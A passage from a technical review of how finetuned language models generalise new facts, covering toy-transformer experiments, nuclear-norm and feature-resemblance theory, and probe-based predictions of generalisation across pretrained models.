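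Joint pretraining therefore does not guarantee that a new entity learned through one task will enter the representation that other tasks use. A clean map in a pretrained model shows how the model represents the cities it knows, but not where a gradient step will put a new one. Concept reuse and store-and-extract require the right concept and circuits to exist, and they also require training to write the new information into the representation those circuits take as input.

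Yang and Park provide causal evidence that the representation matters, using the same kind of world. They took models that generalised badly after finetuning and trained them to imitate the activations of a model that generalised well, by adding the loss

‖h₅(x) − h₅ᵗᵉᵃᶜʰᵉʳ(x)‖²

where h₅ is the activation after layer 5 and x is ordinary pretraining text. They kept this loss during finetuning. Accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups of cities rose to 0.28 in one poor model and 0.27 in another. When a poor model instead imitated the good model's predictions of the next character, the two agreed more often, but accuracy stayed at 0.07. Imitating activations also raised accuracy on mixed questions in a model whose pretraining had left the two groups on separate maps, which finetuning on the missing relations had failed to do. These experiments taught models a new task about old cities,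 so they don't show that a better map would have let distances integrate Atlantis.

### Why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could learn from distances

The compass directions in the GPT data are the obvious difference from Park's distance-only finetune, but they probably aren't a sufficient explanation. In Park's experiments, pairing distances with another task tended to give worse results than training on the other task alone. Those pairings didn't necessarily fail, though, so the directions may still have helped.

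A more promising difference is that Atlantis was new, whereas City 50337 was a new name for a place the models already knew. In the calculation above, training can set *s* and *p* separately because nothing ties them together. Under concept reuse, finetuning would instead link the code name to the existing representation of Paris, which already has both components in the right proportions, and every task could use them. One could test this in Park's set-up by giving a familiar city a second number and training on distances alone, but he did not report such an experiment.

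Pretraining also differed, since ordinary text puts cities in many more kinds of sentence than Park's seven tasks do, and often mentions a distance and a country together. Meng and colleagues found that the choice of tasks can matter more than their number. They finetuned small transformers on 20 examples of subtracting one from an integer. A model pretrained on eight tasks, including adding one, reached 72% accuracy. Without that related task, accuracy fell to 17%. A model pretrained on 16 tasks, also including adding one, reached only 21%. It had the same total amount of training, so less for each task, but doubling the total raised accuracy only to 36%. Large models may similarly have learned the particular related tasks that help with distances, though nobody has identified which tasks these would be.

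The difference in scoring may also exaggerate the contrast, since a model may be able to answer "Paris" from only a rough location, whereas Park's models had to produce a precise angle or area.

### Facts that a model memorises but can't retrieve

The biography experiments in *Physics of Language Models* help explain what makes a stored fact usable. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. When each person had one biography, with the facts always in this order, a model finetuned on questions about half of the people answered questions about the rest with 9.7% accuracy. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, accuracy was 96.6%.

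Probes suggested that the first model had learned to predict a person's employer from the combination of facts that came before it. A nearly linear classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. A question gives only the name, so the model could not use those earlier facts to answer it. In the model with varied biographies, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. The results for birth date also fit this explanation. Birth date always came straight after the name in the fixed order, and it was the only fact the first model could retrieve reasonably often, in 33% of cases.

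Only some people needed varied biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five biographies each, accuracy for people who still had only one rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model seems to have learned to attach facts to names from the people with five biographies, and then did the same for those with one. Mixing the questions into pretraining also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy without any variation in the biographies. This resembles Feng and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to extract facts when it sees facts and their implications together.

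The data for City 50337 were varied in a way that let the model predict the distances well only by attaching information to the code name. Park's distance data were varied in the same way, and his model attached enough information to each new city's number to get the distances right, but it could not use the new cities for other tasks. Attaching information to a name is therefore necessary for this kind of learning but not sufficient, because the information must also be in a form that other circuits can use.

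### The stages of learning to combine facts

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, examined how a model acquires the ability to chain facts without writing out the steps. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts and two-hop questions. Some facts appeared both alone and within two-hop training questions, and others only alone. The ability developed in three stages:

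1. The model memorised the facts and the training questions, but could answer almost no new questions.
2. It began to answer new questions if both facts had been part of other two-hop questions.
3. Much later, it could also answer when the first fact had appeared only alone.

The model never learned to answer questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own. When the researchers removed particular facts from the second position in the training questions, the model failed on exactly the new questions that needed them there. This could explain the failures with pairs such as Russ and Hay, where training had never used the second fact as a second step. A fact from pretraining has presumably been used that way many times.

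The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) credits Boshi Wang and colleagues with first observing, in 2024, the shift from memorising to generalising on such questions. This shift is a case of *grokking*, where a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. A finetune that stops soon after the training loss levels off may end before the model generalises.

The answer to the first step could be read from the model's activations long before the model could use it. In the first stage, the logit lens identified this intermediate answer in 92% of cases for facts that had been part of two-hop questions. But copying the activation into another question almost never produced the corresponding answer until the model had generalised. By then, the activations for a given intermediate answer had become similar across questions. This supports the suggestion that two invented facts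 fail to combine because "Hay" takes one form when the model retrieves it and another when the model reads it. Similar activations were not enough, though, since in larger models and on three-step questions they appeared well before the correct answers did.

The rigid format of the questions may have helped. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch on multi-step mathematics problems. The model learned to solve new problems without writing out the steps, but only when the training problems followed a fixed pattern. When the patterns varied, it tended to overfit one of them.

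### What small models can't show about large ones

Training on an invented world can show that something is possible. Park's model is a counterexample to the claim that joint pretraining always leads a model to share what it learns about a new entity, but it doesn't show how often large models fail in this way. Ye and colleagues likewise call their findings preliminary guidance for large language models, which have far richer knowledge and probably combine it differently.

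Park's model differs from the GPT models in more than size. It was trained only on seven kinds of geometry, and a new city in its world can't turn out to be a familiar one. That world also has no countries or food, so the model can't be asked the kind of questions that made the GPT results surprising. Larger transformers trained on the same data would have the same limitations.

Yang and Park moved closer to real text by using Pythia, a family of public language models that includes ten versions of the same model with different random seeds. They finetuned these on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked two-hop questions about people whose facts the model had never had to combine. The worst version with 160 million parameters answered 22% correctly. Training it to imitate a better version's activations near the last layer raised this to 40%, compared with 26% when it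 imitated its own original activations. In versions with 410 million parameters, imitating a better model beat this control in 22 of 24 settings in the deepest layers tested, but imitation in shallower layers added little or nothing. So the representation formed in pretraining also affects what finetuning can achieve in a model trained on ordinary text. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the task required chaining two stated facts rather than inferring a hidden one from many observations.

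## What theory proves about simplified transformers

Experiments on small transformers show which solution gradient descent reached, but not why it reached that one when others fit the training data equally well. Proving anything about the reason requires simplifying the transformer further, usually to a single layer. Huang and colleagues did this for low-rank association, the tendency toward weight changes that link facts with shared structure.

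Their task extends the earlier table of Alice and Raul. Each city goes with exactly one language. For every city, the training data include both the city (the fact) and the language (the implication) for m_train residents, but only the city for another m_test residents. The model is tested on the missing languages. It reads a name, a relation ("lives in" or "speaks") and a marker that ends the prompt, then predicts the answer.

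### Two versions of a one-layer model

The model has one attention head and no MLP block, and it leaves out the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights. For their main theorem, the researchers also fix the attention so that the name and the relation always count equally. The score of an answer *a* is then the sum of two entries in a table W:

score(*a*) = W(*a*, name) + W(*a*, relation)

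The entries for "speaks" can raise the scores of all the languages above those of all the cities. Which language scores highest depends only on the entries for the person's name.

In a real transformer's attention layer, W is the product of two matrices, W = OVᵀ. The value matrix V extracts information from a token, and the output matrix O writes it into the activation. Theorists often merge the two and train W directly. This simplifies the algebra, and the merged model can represent the same functions if O and V are wide enough.

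Huang and colleagues trained both versions on data about 80 people, four in each of 20 cities, that gave the language of only one person per city. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly. The version with separate matrices also gave every missing language correctly, while the merged version failed to generalise. The two versions have the same possible solutions, so the difference must come from which of them gradient descent reaches.

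### Why separate matrices fill the gap

Once a model gets every training example right, gradient descent can still lower the loss by enlarging the weights, which moves the correct answers further ahead of the wrong ones. The weights grow without limit, so the theory describes the direction in which they grow. Earlier mathematical work connects that direction to an optimisation problem:

minimise the size of the weights, subject to score(correct) − score(wrong) ≥ 1

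The condition covers every training question and every wrong answer. "Size" means the sum of the squares of all the numbers that training adjusts. In the merged version, these are the entries of W, so the problem minimises the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the separate version, they are the entries of O and V. The smallest half-sum of squares that can produce a given W is its *nuclear norm*:

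‖W‖\* = min ½(‖O‖² + ‖V‖²), over all O and V with OVᵀ = W

The nuclear norm is also the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs along perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

The table of Alice and Raul is far simpler than the problem in the theorem, but it shows the effect of the two norms. Alice's row is (1, 1), and Raul's is (1, x), because the data don't give his language. For a two-by-two matrix with singular values σ₁ and σ₂, σ₁² + σ₂² equals the sum of the squared entries, here 3 + x², and σ₁σ₂ equals the size of the determinant, here |x − 1|. Since (σ₁ + σ₂)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2σ₁σ₂,

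nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

Frobenius norm = √(3 + x²)

| Raul's score for French (x) | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when x is 0, because any other value adds to the sum of squares. The nuclear norm is smallest when x is 1, because leaving Raul's language blank would require a second pattern, which adds more to the norm than filling in the entry does.

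Single gradient steps have the same tendency. With separate matrices, each name and each answer has its own vector, and the score is their dot product. Training on Alice pulls the vectors for Paris and French towards hers, and so towards each other. Training on Raul's city then pulls his vector towards the one for Paris, and so partly towards the one for French. In the merged version, every score is a separate number. In examples about where Raul lives, all the languages are equally wrong answers, so training on them gives French no advantage over Japanese.

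### How many people need both facts

In the full problem with separate matrices, the theorem gives a minimum lead for each missing implication. At the solution of the optimisation problem, the correct answer's score exceeds that of every wrong answer by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

In the merged version, the correct language leads the other languages by exactly 0.

The minimum lead depends only on the ratio of the two groups, not on the number of people or cities. If the data give both facts for half of each city's residents, the minimum is 1, the same as required for trained answers. It is 0.5 if the data give both facts for 20% of residents, and about 0.1 for 1%. In principle, any share above zero is enough, as long as every city has someone whose language is in the data.

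The toy table can show where the square root comes from. With one Alice and four Rauls, which matches the 20% case, the squared nuclear norm for x up to 1 is

6 + 4x² + 4(1 − x) = (2x − 1)² + 9

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.5, where it is 3.00. Setting x = 1 would give the table rank one but raise the nuclear norm to 3.16. The preference is therefore not strictly for the lowest rank, and with few complete rows, it fills in the missing entry only partly.

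A partial entry still gives the right answer, because French only needs the highest score, but it makes the model less confident. With 20 cities and the 20% share, if training has scaled the solution's weights up tenfold, a language from the training data has a probability above 99% and a missing one about 88%. Further growth in the weights closes the gap, but finetuning may stop before then.

### What the proof leaves open

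The theorem assumes that the model can fit the data and that the solutions of the optimisation problem meet a technical condition on their form. Even under these assumptions, the argument for separate matrices is incomplete. The proof shows that training heads towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but the guaranteed lead applies to the minimum itself. Earlier work closes this gap for problems with two classes. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the same holds with more classes, and the run with 80 people is consistent with this conjecture.

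The proof that the merged version fails also holds when attention is trainable, if the weights start from particular uniform values. The loss on missing languages then never falls below the natural logarithm of the number of languages, which is the loss from giving each language an equal probability. For 20 languages this is about 3.0. The corresponding analysis of separate matrices with trainable attention remains to be done.

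Transformers keep O and V separate, so the version that generalises is also the more realistic one. LoRA's correction BA is also a product of two trained matrices, so the same preference may shape it. But the theorem describes the limit that a model with no earlier knowledge approaches as training continues indefinitely. A short finetune stops long before that limit, and its result depends heavily on the weights it started from.

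### Tests on five language models

Huang and colleagues ran the earlier comparison of real and shuffled city-language pairs as part of a larger set of tests on five pretrained models. The other tests used three more kinds of invented pair, and the training data again gave the implication for only 20% of the people. For the other 80%, the table shows the mean rank of the correct implication among ten candidates (the five facts and the five implications). Lower is better, and each score averages three runs.

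| Model | City and language, true pairs | City and language, shuffled | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

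A model that ordered all ten candidates at random would score 4.5 on average. A fairer baseline is 2.0, the score of a model that has learned which five candidates are possible answers but guesses among them. On the invented pairs, 17 of the 20 scores are better than 2.0, but only half are below 1. The models extended meaningless associations to new people from as few as four examples per pair, though much less reliably than they extended true ones.

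The near-perfect scores on the true pairs are weak evidence about the theorem. Feng and colleagues found that models can name the language of a new person's city after learning only the city, so the 20% of examples with languages may have been unnecessary. The invented pairs are a better test, because the models could learn them only from finetuning.

Even there, low-rank association isn't the only explanation. A one-layer model can't retrieve a city and then look up its language, so it has to connect the person's name to the language directly. A model with dozens of layers could learn which invented language goes with each city, then retrieve the person's city and look up its language. Either mechanism would produce good scores in this table. All the scores also come from the 20% share, so they can't show whether performance follows the square root of the ratio.

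### Correct inference and false association

Low-rank association produces the conclusion "Raul codes in Java" as readily as "Raul speaks French", because relabeling a column doesn't change its numbers. The conclusion about French is better only because of facts about the world that the table doesn't contain.

Huang and colleagues therefore argue that one mechanism produces both useful generalisation and some of the hallucination that follows finetuning on new facts. The proof supports this for their one-layer model, but in a pretrained model, earlier knowledge can favour some associations over others. Across the five models, the mean rank averaged 0.04 for true pairs of cities and languages, 0.61 for sports and music, and 1.87 for shuffled cities and languages. The theorem alone would predict the same result for all three, because its tokens start with no connections to one another.

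The theorem also assumes that the pattern has no exceptions. A developer who wanted to prevent the false conclusion about Java would probably add examples of Parisians who use other languages, but the theorem doesn't cover such data.

### When two entities come to share features

Alice and Raul's shared row in the table has a counterpart inside the model, where training can give two entities similar features because they share a property. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, analysed how this happens during training. In their example, the training data state that a pika has feathers, that a finch has feathers and that a pika is a bird. The model should conclude that a finch is a bird. (Pikas are in fact small mammals, but the test measures only whether the second property transfers.)

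Their model has one layer with trainable attention. A value matrix turns each entity into a feature vector, and a final layer predicts the answer from it. They train the attention and value matrices first, then freeze them and train the final layer. They prove that the model gets every analogy right after a finite amount of training if the data contain all three kinds of statement and repeat the two about feathers often enough. The feature vectors of the two entities become almost parallel, so whatever the final layer learns about the pika also applies to the finch. Unlike the nuclear-norm result, this one doesn't assume unlimited training.

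They also proved results for two training orders:

1. If the model first learns that both animals have feathers, and then that the pika is a bird, it gets every analogy right.
2. If it first learns that the finch has feathers and the pika is a bird, and only then that the pika has feathers, it fits all the training data but does no better than chance on the analogies.

In the second order, nothing in the first phase connects the two animals, and their features end up almost at right angles. The second phase can't repair this, because the proof keeps the value matrix frozen and trains only the final layer. The failure therefore depends partly on a simplification. But when Xu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2 on synthetic data, with no layers frozen, the second order still failed almost completely. They also finetuned three pretrained models on ordinary sentences, such as statements that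 chairs and sofas are for resting and that a sofa is furniture. The percentages show how often the model completed the analogy:

| Model | All statements together | Shared property first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on synthetic data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The pretrained models did much worse in the second order, but not as badly as the simplified transformer in the theorem, which fails completely. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught pretrained models implications before facts. Some of the remaining success may come from pretraining, since a model has already learned that chairs are furniture.

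The evidence that similar features cause the success is weaker in the largest model, Qwen 3 8B. Ordinary similarity measurements separated its training orders less clearly, so the researchers kept only the strongest 20% of MLP activations at certain tokens. The similarities were then 0.38 for both successful versions and 0.27 for the other. The researchers suggest that the new measure removes irrelevant parts of the activations, and it may, but they adopted it after the simpler one gave a less clear result.

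### A bridge between two facts

The same proof may explain why some models learn two invented facts but can't combine them. To work out where Russ's spouse was born from "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a model has to use Hay first as an answer and then as a subject. In the one-layer model, these roles are unrelated, so learning to produce "Hay" after "Russ" doesn't make Russ's features resemble those the model computes for the input "Hay".

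Xu and colleagues add a third kind of training example, an *identity bridge*, in which the prompt contains Hay and the correct answer is also Hay. Russ and Hay then have in common that both lead to the answer "Hay", so the two-hop question becomes an analogy, and what the model has learned about Hay's birthplace transfers to Russ. They prove that the model answers every two-hop question correctly when trained with the bridge and performs at chance without it. In GPT-2 trained on synthetic data, accuracy was 99.7% with the bridge and 0% without it.

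This makes precise the earlier suggestion that the model represents "Hay" differently when retrieving it than when reading it. But the trained model gives Russ some of Hay's features instead of taking two steps. This shortcut could cause errors, such as giving Hay's birthplace when someone asks where Russ was born. The test questions don't check for such errors.

### Covering the ways a fact was written

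In the task about cities and languages, the relation "speaks" is always the same token, which makes it easier to generalise from very few examples. Real text expresses one relation in many ways. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* includes this variation and studies a model with both attention and an MLP block. The pretraining data contains each common fact in K different phrasings, drawn from a pool of R phrasings with the same meaning. The model is then finetuned on Q of the common facts in a question format and tested on the remaining common facts in the same format.

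For sufficiently large Q, the proof bounds the error on facts that finetuning never revisited:

error ≤ R · exp(−QK² / 2R²)

The MLP block stores a fact together with the phrasings in which it appeared. Finetuning on a question about one fact connects the question format to the phrasings of that fact, and through them to other facts that appeared in the same phrasings. Finetuning therefore needs to cover nearly every phrasing, but not every fact.

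With a pool of 20 phrasings, five phrasings for each fact and 200 finetuning questions, the bound is about 4%. With only one phrasing for each fact, reaching the same bound would take 5,000 questions. These figures show how the formula behaves, but they aren't predictions for a real model, because the theorem also contains constants of unknown size. If QK/R is too small, the error can stay above a fixed level even though the weights contain the facts. Low-rank finetuning can also succeed, but the proof requires more questions for it. Training for too long can do harm, because the question format itself starts to make the answers in the finetuning data more likely.

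The pretraining data contains all of these facts explicitly, so the proof is about retrieval and doesn't show how a model infers a latent fact. But a model that has inferred one must still connect it to questions in a new format. The result suggests that a positive share of complete examples may not be enough when those examples cover only some of the ways the model has stored a relation. It also gives another reason a model could hold a latent fact in its weights and still fail to answer a direct question about it.

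### A new name for a familiar city

All three proofs assume that different tokens start with vectors at right angles, so "Paris" is initially no more connected to "France" than to any other word. Finetuning on City 50337 starts from a pretrained model that already has such connections. The proofs show how training can create shared structure in a model that starts with none, so they are more relevant to pretraining than to a short finetune.

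These results also deal with single clues that settle the answer. Knowing that Raul lives in Paris is enough to infer his language from the rule in the training data, but no single distance is enough to identify City 50337. Low-rank structure could combine many distances. Squared distances between points on a flat map form a table of rank at most four, however many points there are, so a preference for low rank could help to fill in a new city's missing distances. Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish this, because it is about choosing among separate answers rather than predicting numbers.

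Feature resemblance seems to fit City 50337 better, because the code name and Paris share hundreds of distances and the model could extend Paris's country to the code name. But the order of training differs from both orders in the proof. The model learns Paris's distances and country together in pretraining, before it sees the code name, and finetuning then has to give the code name the features of Paris. If the value matrix were frozen, as in the second phase of the proof, the code name's features couldn't move towards those of Paris, and the analogy would fail. Ordinary finetuning can move them, and if feature resemblance explains GPT-3.5's success with City 50337, finetuning must have done something like this.

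## Predicting generalisation from the model before finetuning

If finetuning builds on connections formed in pretraining, researchers should be able to examine a model before finetuning and predict which new facts will generalise beyond the training examples. Mehri and Schütze tested this on 70 relations in each of 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

Mehri and Schütze call a fact *active* if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and *inert* if the model can recall it but it doesn't support such generalisation on the given task. They expected facts to be active when a linear probe could already decode them from the pretrained model's activations.

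### From continents to animals

The experiment needs a relation that is new to the model but has the same structure as one it has already learned. To make one, the researchers take a learned relation, such as the one from places to continents, and randomly assign an animal to each answer. For example, if Europe is assigned the crab and Asia the zebra, Paris goes with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra. The finetuning data never mention continents, so "European places go with the crab" is a latent fact.

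The prompts describe a novel in which each entry in a book has an animal emblem, so that training doesn't teach the model false claims about the real world. One prompt ends with "The emblem of Italy shows the", and the model learns to continue with "crab". Each place appears in four wordings, and training makes 20 passes through the data, so the model sees every fact 80 times. Training can change all the weights.

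The test uses a fifth wording and a place that the finetuning data left out, as in "The medallion of Munich features the". The model is correct if it scores "crab" above every other animal in the relation. The pretraining data presumably included text about Munich but never about Munich's animal, so the model has to group Munich with Paris and Italy to be reliably correct.

For all 70 relations, every model learned the animals of its training places perfectly. The relations differed only in how well the models did on the places left out of training.

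### Recall, generalisation and readability

The researchers measured three things for each model and relation. *Recall* is the pretrained model's accuracy on the original relation, such as completing "Paris is located in" with "Europe". *Generalisation* is the finetuned model's accuracy on the new labels of held-out subjects, such as Munich. *Readability*, our name for what they call *Pre-linearity*, is how accurately a linear probe can read the original answer from the pretrained model's activation for the subject.

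All three measures give each possible answer equal weight. If 90 of 100 places were in Europe and 10 in Asia, a model that always answered "Europe" would be right 90% of the time but would score only 50%.

The probe reads the activation **h** at the last token of the subject. An activation has thousands of entries, and some relations have only a few dozen subjects, so an unrestricted classifier could fit almost any grouping. The researchers therefore use principal component analysis to find the 16 directions along which the subjects' activations vary most. For each direction **v**ₖ, they compute

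zₖ = **v**ₖ · (**h** − **μ**) / σₖ

where **μ** is the average activation and σₖ is the standard deviation along that direction. The probe then uses these 16 numbers to predict the continent. The researchers fixed the number of directions in advance and didn't tune it for any model or relation.

They also have to choose a layer without letting a lucky choice inflate the score, which they do with nested cross-validation. With 100 finetuning places, the procedure would be:

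1. Set aside ten places and divide the other 90 into five groups of 18.
2. For each layer, fit the probe on four groups and test it on the fifth, using each group once as the test. Keep the layer with the best accuracy.
3. Refit the probe at that layer on all 90 places and predict the continents of the ten set aside.
4. Repeat this with a different ten until every place has a prediction from a probe that never saw it.

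This procedure doesn't use Munich or the other held-out places. If the researchers had also scored the probe on them, an unusually easy set of places could have raised both readability and generalisation, creating an accidental correlation between them. Excluding these places also makes readability a real prediction, because it uses no information about the cases to be predicted.

Finally, the researchers subtract the score a probe would get by always giving the most common answer, which is about one divided by the number of answers. A perfect probe therefore scores about 0.80 on a relation with five answers and 0.98 on one with 50, which is one reason to control for the number of answers.

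### Readable relations generalise better

Of the 70 relations, 53 came from the BEAR benchmark and 11 from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). The researchers built the other six from 300 towns, for example by sorting them into bands of population or longitude. Every relation had at least five answers, each with at least five subjects.

The table gives the range across the 11 models. Each correlation is calculated across the 70 relations within one model. To control for a property, the researchers remove whatever a linear formula can predict from it and correlate what remains.

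| Predictor of generalisation | Controlling for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Readability | Number of answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Readability | Number of finetuning subjects | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Readability | Frequency of subjects in pretraining text | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Readability | All four | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
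| Recall | Readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Readability alone accounts for roughly 76% to 85% of the variation in generalisation between relations (the squares of the correlations, 0.87 and 0.92). Recall predicts generalisation less well, and part of its apparent predictive value arises because models tend to recall readable relations well. In most of the models, recall still adds some information beyond readability.

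The choice of labels barely affected the correlation. On MiniCPM5-2B-Base, the smallest model, the researchers replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Three runs with different random assignments and training seeds gave 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. The consistency across models is also reassuring, but the models were all trained on overlapping kinds of text and may share the same confounds.

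### Mistakes that match the probe

A model's wrong answers give some evidence about how it treats individual places. If a finetuned model gives Munich the zebra, it has treated Munich as an Asian city. The researchers translated 37,571 errors back into original answers in this way and compared them with several possible explanations, including the probe's three highest-ranked answers for the place, the pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers, and the most common answer among the most similar training places. When several explanations matched an error, the researchers divided the credit among them.

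The probe's answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 11.5% for the pretrained model's answers. To estimate how much of this was coincidence, the researchers shuffled each finetuned model's wrong answers among its errors, and the shares fell to 8.8% and 7.3%. The link between the errors and the probe is therefore real, but nearly four fifths of the credit went to other explanations or to none.

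This comparison gives evidence about how a finetuned model finds the animal. If the model retrieved Munich's continent, as it would if asked, and then looked up the animal for that continent, its mistakes should resemble the pretrained model's mistakes about continents. They resemble the probe's mistakes more, which suggests that finetuning often uses the arrangement of the activations directly. The evidence is modest, because the model may recall continents differently when the prompt is about a novel.

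### What finetuning reuses

Renaming Europe "crab" only changes the name of one of the probe's outputs, so a probe trained to predict animals would have exactly the same accuracy as one trained to predict continents. The readability score measures how well a simple classifier could learn the new relation without changing the model. Finetuning changed all the weights, yet it generalised best on the relations that such a classifier would also have learned well.

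*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a paper on delayed generalisation, offers a possible theoretical reason. When training barely changes a network's features, the network behaves like a classifier on fixed features, and probe accuracy matches test accuracy. The two stop matching when training reshapes the features. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that, for methods that train relatively few parameters, finetuning can become equivalent to fixed-feature learning if a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. Mehri and Schütze trained all the parameters without such a penalty, but they used a low learning rate, so their models' features may also have changed little.

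Concept reuse predicts the main result, because finetuning should generalise across a latent grouping when the pretrained model already represents that grouping in a form finetuning can use. If finetuning could easily form new concepts, it might also have built the missing groupings for the less readable relations, but on those the models learned the training examples and generalised less well. This is only weak evidence against new concept formation, because a relation could have as few as four training subjects per answer. Low-rank association can't explain the result without help from pretraining, because Munich never appears in the finetuning data, so nothing there links it to Paris.

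The model may reuse something less specific than a concept like "Europe". One of the town relations has a band from 16.9° to 37.7° east, which surely isn't a category that models learn from ordinary text. But if the activations arranged towns by longitude, a linear probe could separate the bands, and finetuning could attach an animal to each. High readability shows that the subjects are arranged usefully, but the model may not have represented each group separately before finetuning.

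### Why a known fact might be inert

Models can sometimes give an answer that linear methods can't recover from the subject's activation. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding*, GPT-J, an older open model, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers on that relation. The model presumably retrieves the names nonlinearly. Mehri and Schütze's design would exclude this relation because too few companies share a chief executive.

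A model may also retrieve a fact only when prompted for it. As in the toy calculation for Feng and colleagues' order experiment, training can strengthen a shared link only if its starting point is already active. Training can therefore link Europe to the crab only if "Paris" activates something about Europe in a prompt about emblems. If Europe becomes active only after the words "is located in", training will mostly strengthen separate links from each place to its animal. The fact that Paris is in Europe would then have little effect on generalisation, even though the model can recall it perfectly.

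The biography experiments in *Physics of Language Models* support this explanation, because varying the pretraining text improved both readability and later answers. Even without rewording, giving each person's biography in five random sentence orders instead of one raised accuracy on questions about new people from 4.4% to 70%. But the more varied text could also have helped in other ways.

### Other predictors and their errors

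The idea that readability guides learning predates large language models. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that networks that could use either of two features tended to favour the one that was easier to decode before training, sometimes when the other predicted the label better. Similarly, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues could predict a feature's influence on a finetuned language model from how easy the feature was to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the finetuning data gave for it.

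In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) used a model's outputs instead of its activations. They put about 10,000 different words in place of X in prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", and gave these to Llama 3 models. They fitted a linear map from a model's scores for cities to its scores for countries on half of the words, then tested it on the rest. The method worked well for cities and countries but poorly for some other pairs of related facts, such as chief executives and companies.

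Models generalised new facts correctly only when the linear map fitted well and connected the right answers. The map connected Paris with France, but it connected Indianapolis more strongly with India than with the United States. When a model learned that someone lived in Indianapolis, it also became more likely to place that person in India. A developer could therefore use such a map to predict some specific errors before finetuning, which a single readability score can't do.

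Linear structure can also make a model more likely to guess. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with questions about invented subjects across 15 relations, such as which country the fictitious Tedoso Hall is in. The models made up answers more often for relations that a linear map approximated well, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Structure that helps a model extend what it learned about Paris to Munich may also lead it to assign a country to a place that doesn't exist.

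### Correlation and cause

Mehri and Schütze don't control for how often the subject and its answer occur together in pretraining text, which is a plausible common cause. Across 24 relations, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that this co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with linear structure, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone, which Mehri and Schütze did control for. Text that often mentions Paris and Europe together might make the relation readable and also help the model generalise in some other way. But if co-occurrence helps only by making the relation readable, it is part of the explanation rather than an alternative to it. Controlling for recall probably removes some of the influence of co-occurrence, but we can't tell how much.

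The subjects' names may also contain clues. A Polish town often has a recognisably Polish name, so a probe and a finetuned model could both infer its official language from the spelling without using any knowledge of the town. The researchers dropped two relations about the first and last letters of words, but subtler clues could remain. If they do, the results would still show that finetuning uses structure a probe can read, but that structure wouldn't always come from facts the model had learned.

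All 70 groupings came from relations about real subjects that a model could have learned about in pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether a longer finetune could build a grouping that pretraining never supplied. The result is also not a direct test of code names, because "City 50337" has no useful activation to probe before finetuning.

A probe finds only the grouping that researchers train it to find, so a developer worried about what a dataset might teach would first have to guess the latent fact. Even then, a low score doesn't mean that the information is absent, because a linear probe underestimates information that a model keeps in nonlinear form (*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, 2023). The restriction to 16 directions could also remove a grouping that accounts for little of the variation between subjects.

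Mehri and Schütze neither ran nor proposed a causal test. Lu and colleagues, including Schütze, wrote that establishing a mechanism behind their own correlations would require tests that patch or steer a model's representations. A causal test for generalisation would have to make a relation more or less readable before finetuning while leaving recall unchanged, then check whether generalisation changed. Yang and Park's experiments on small transformers come closest to such a test, since training a model to imitate better activations improved its later generalisation.

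## Experiments that would separate the explanations

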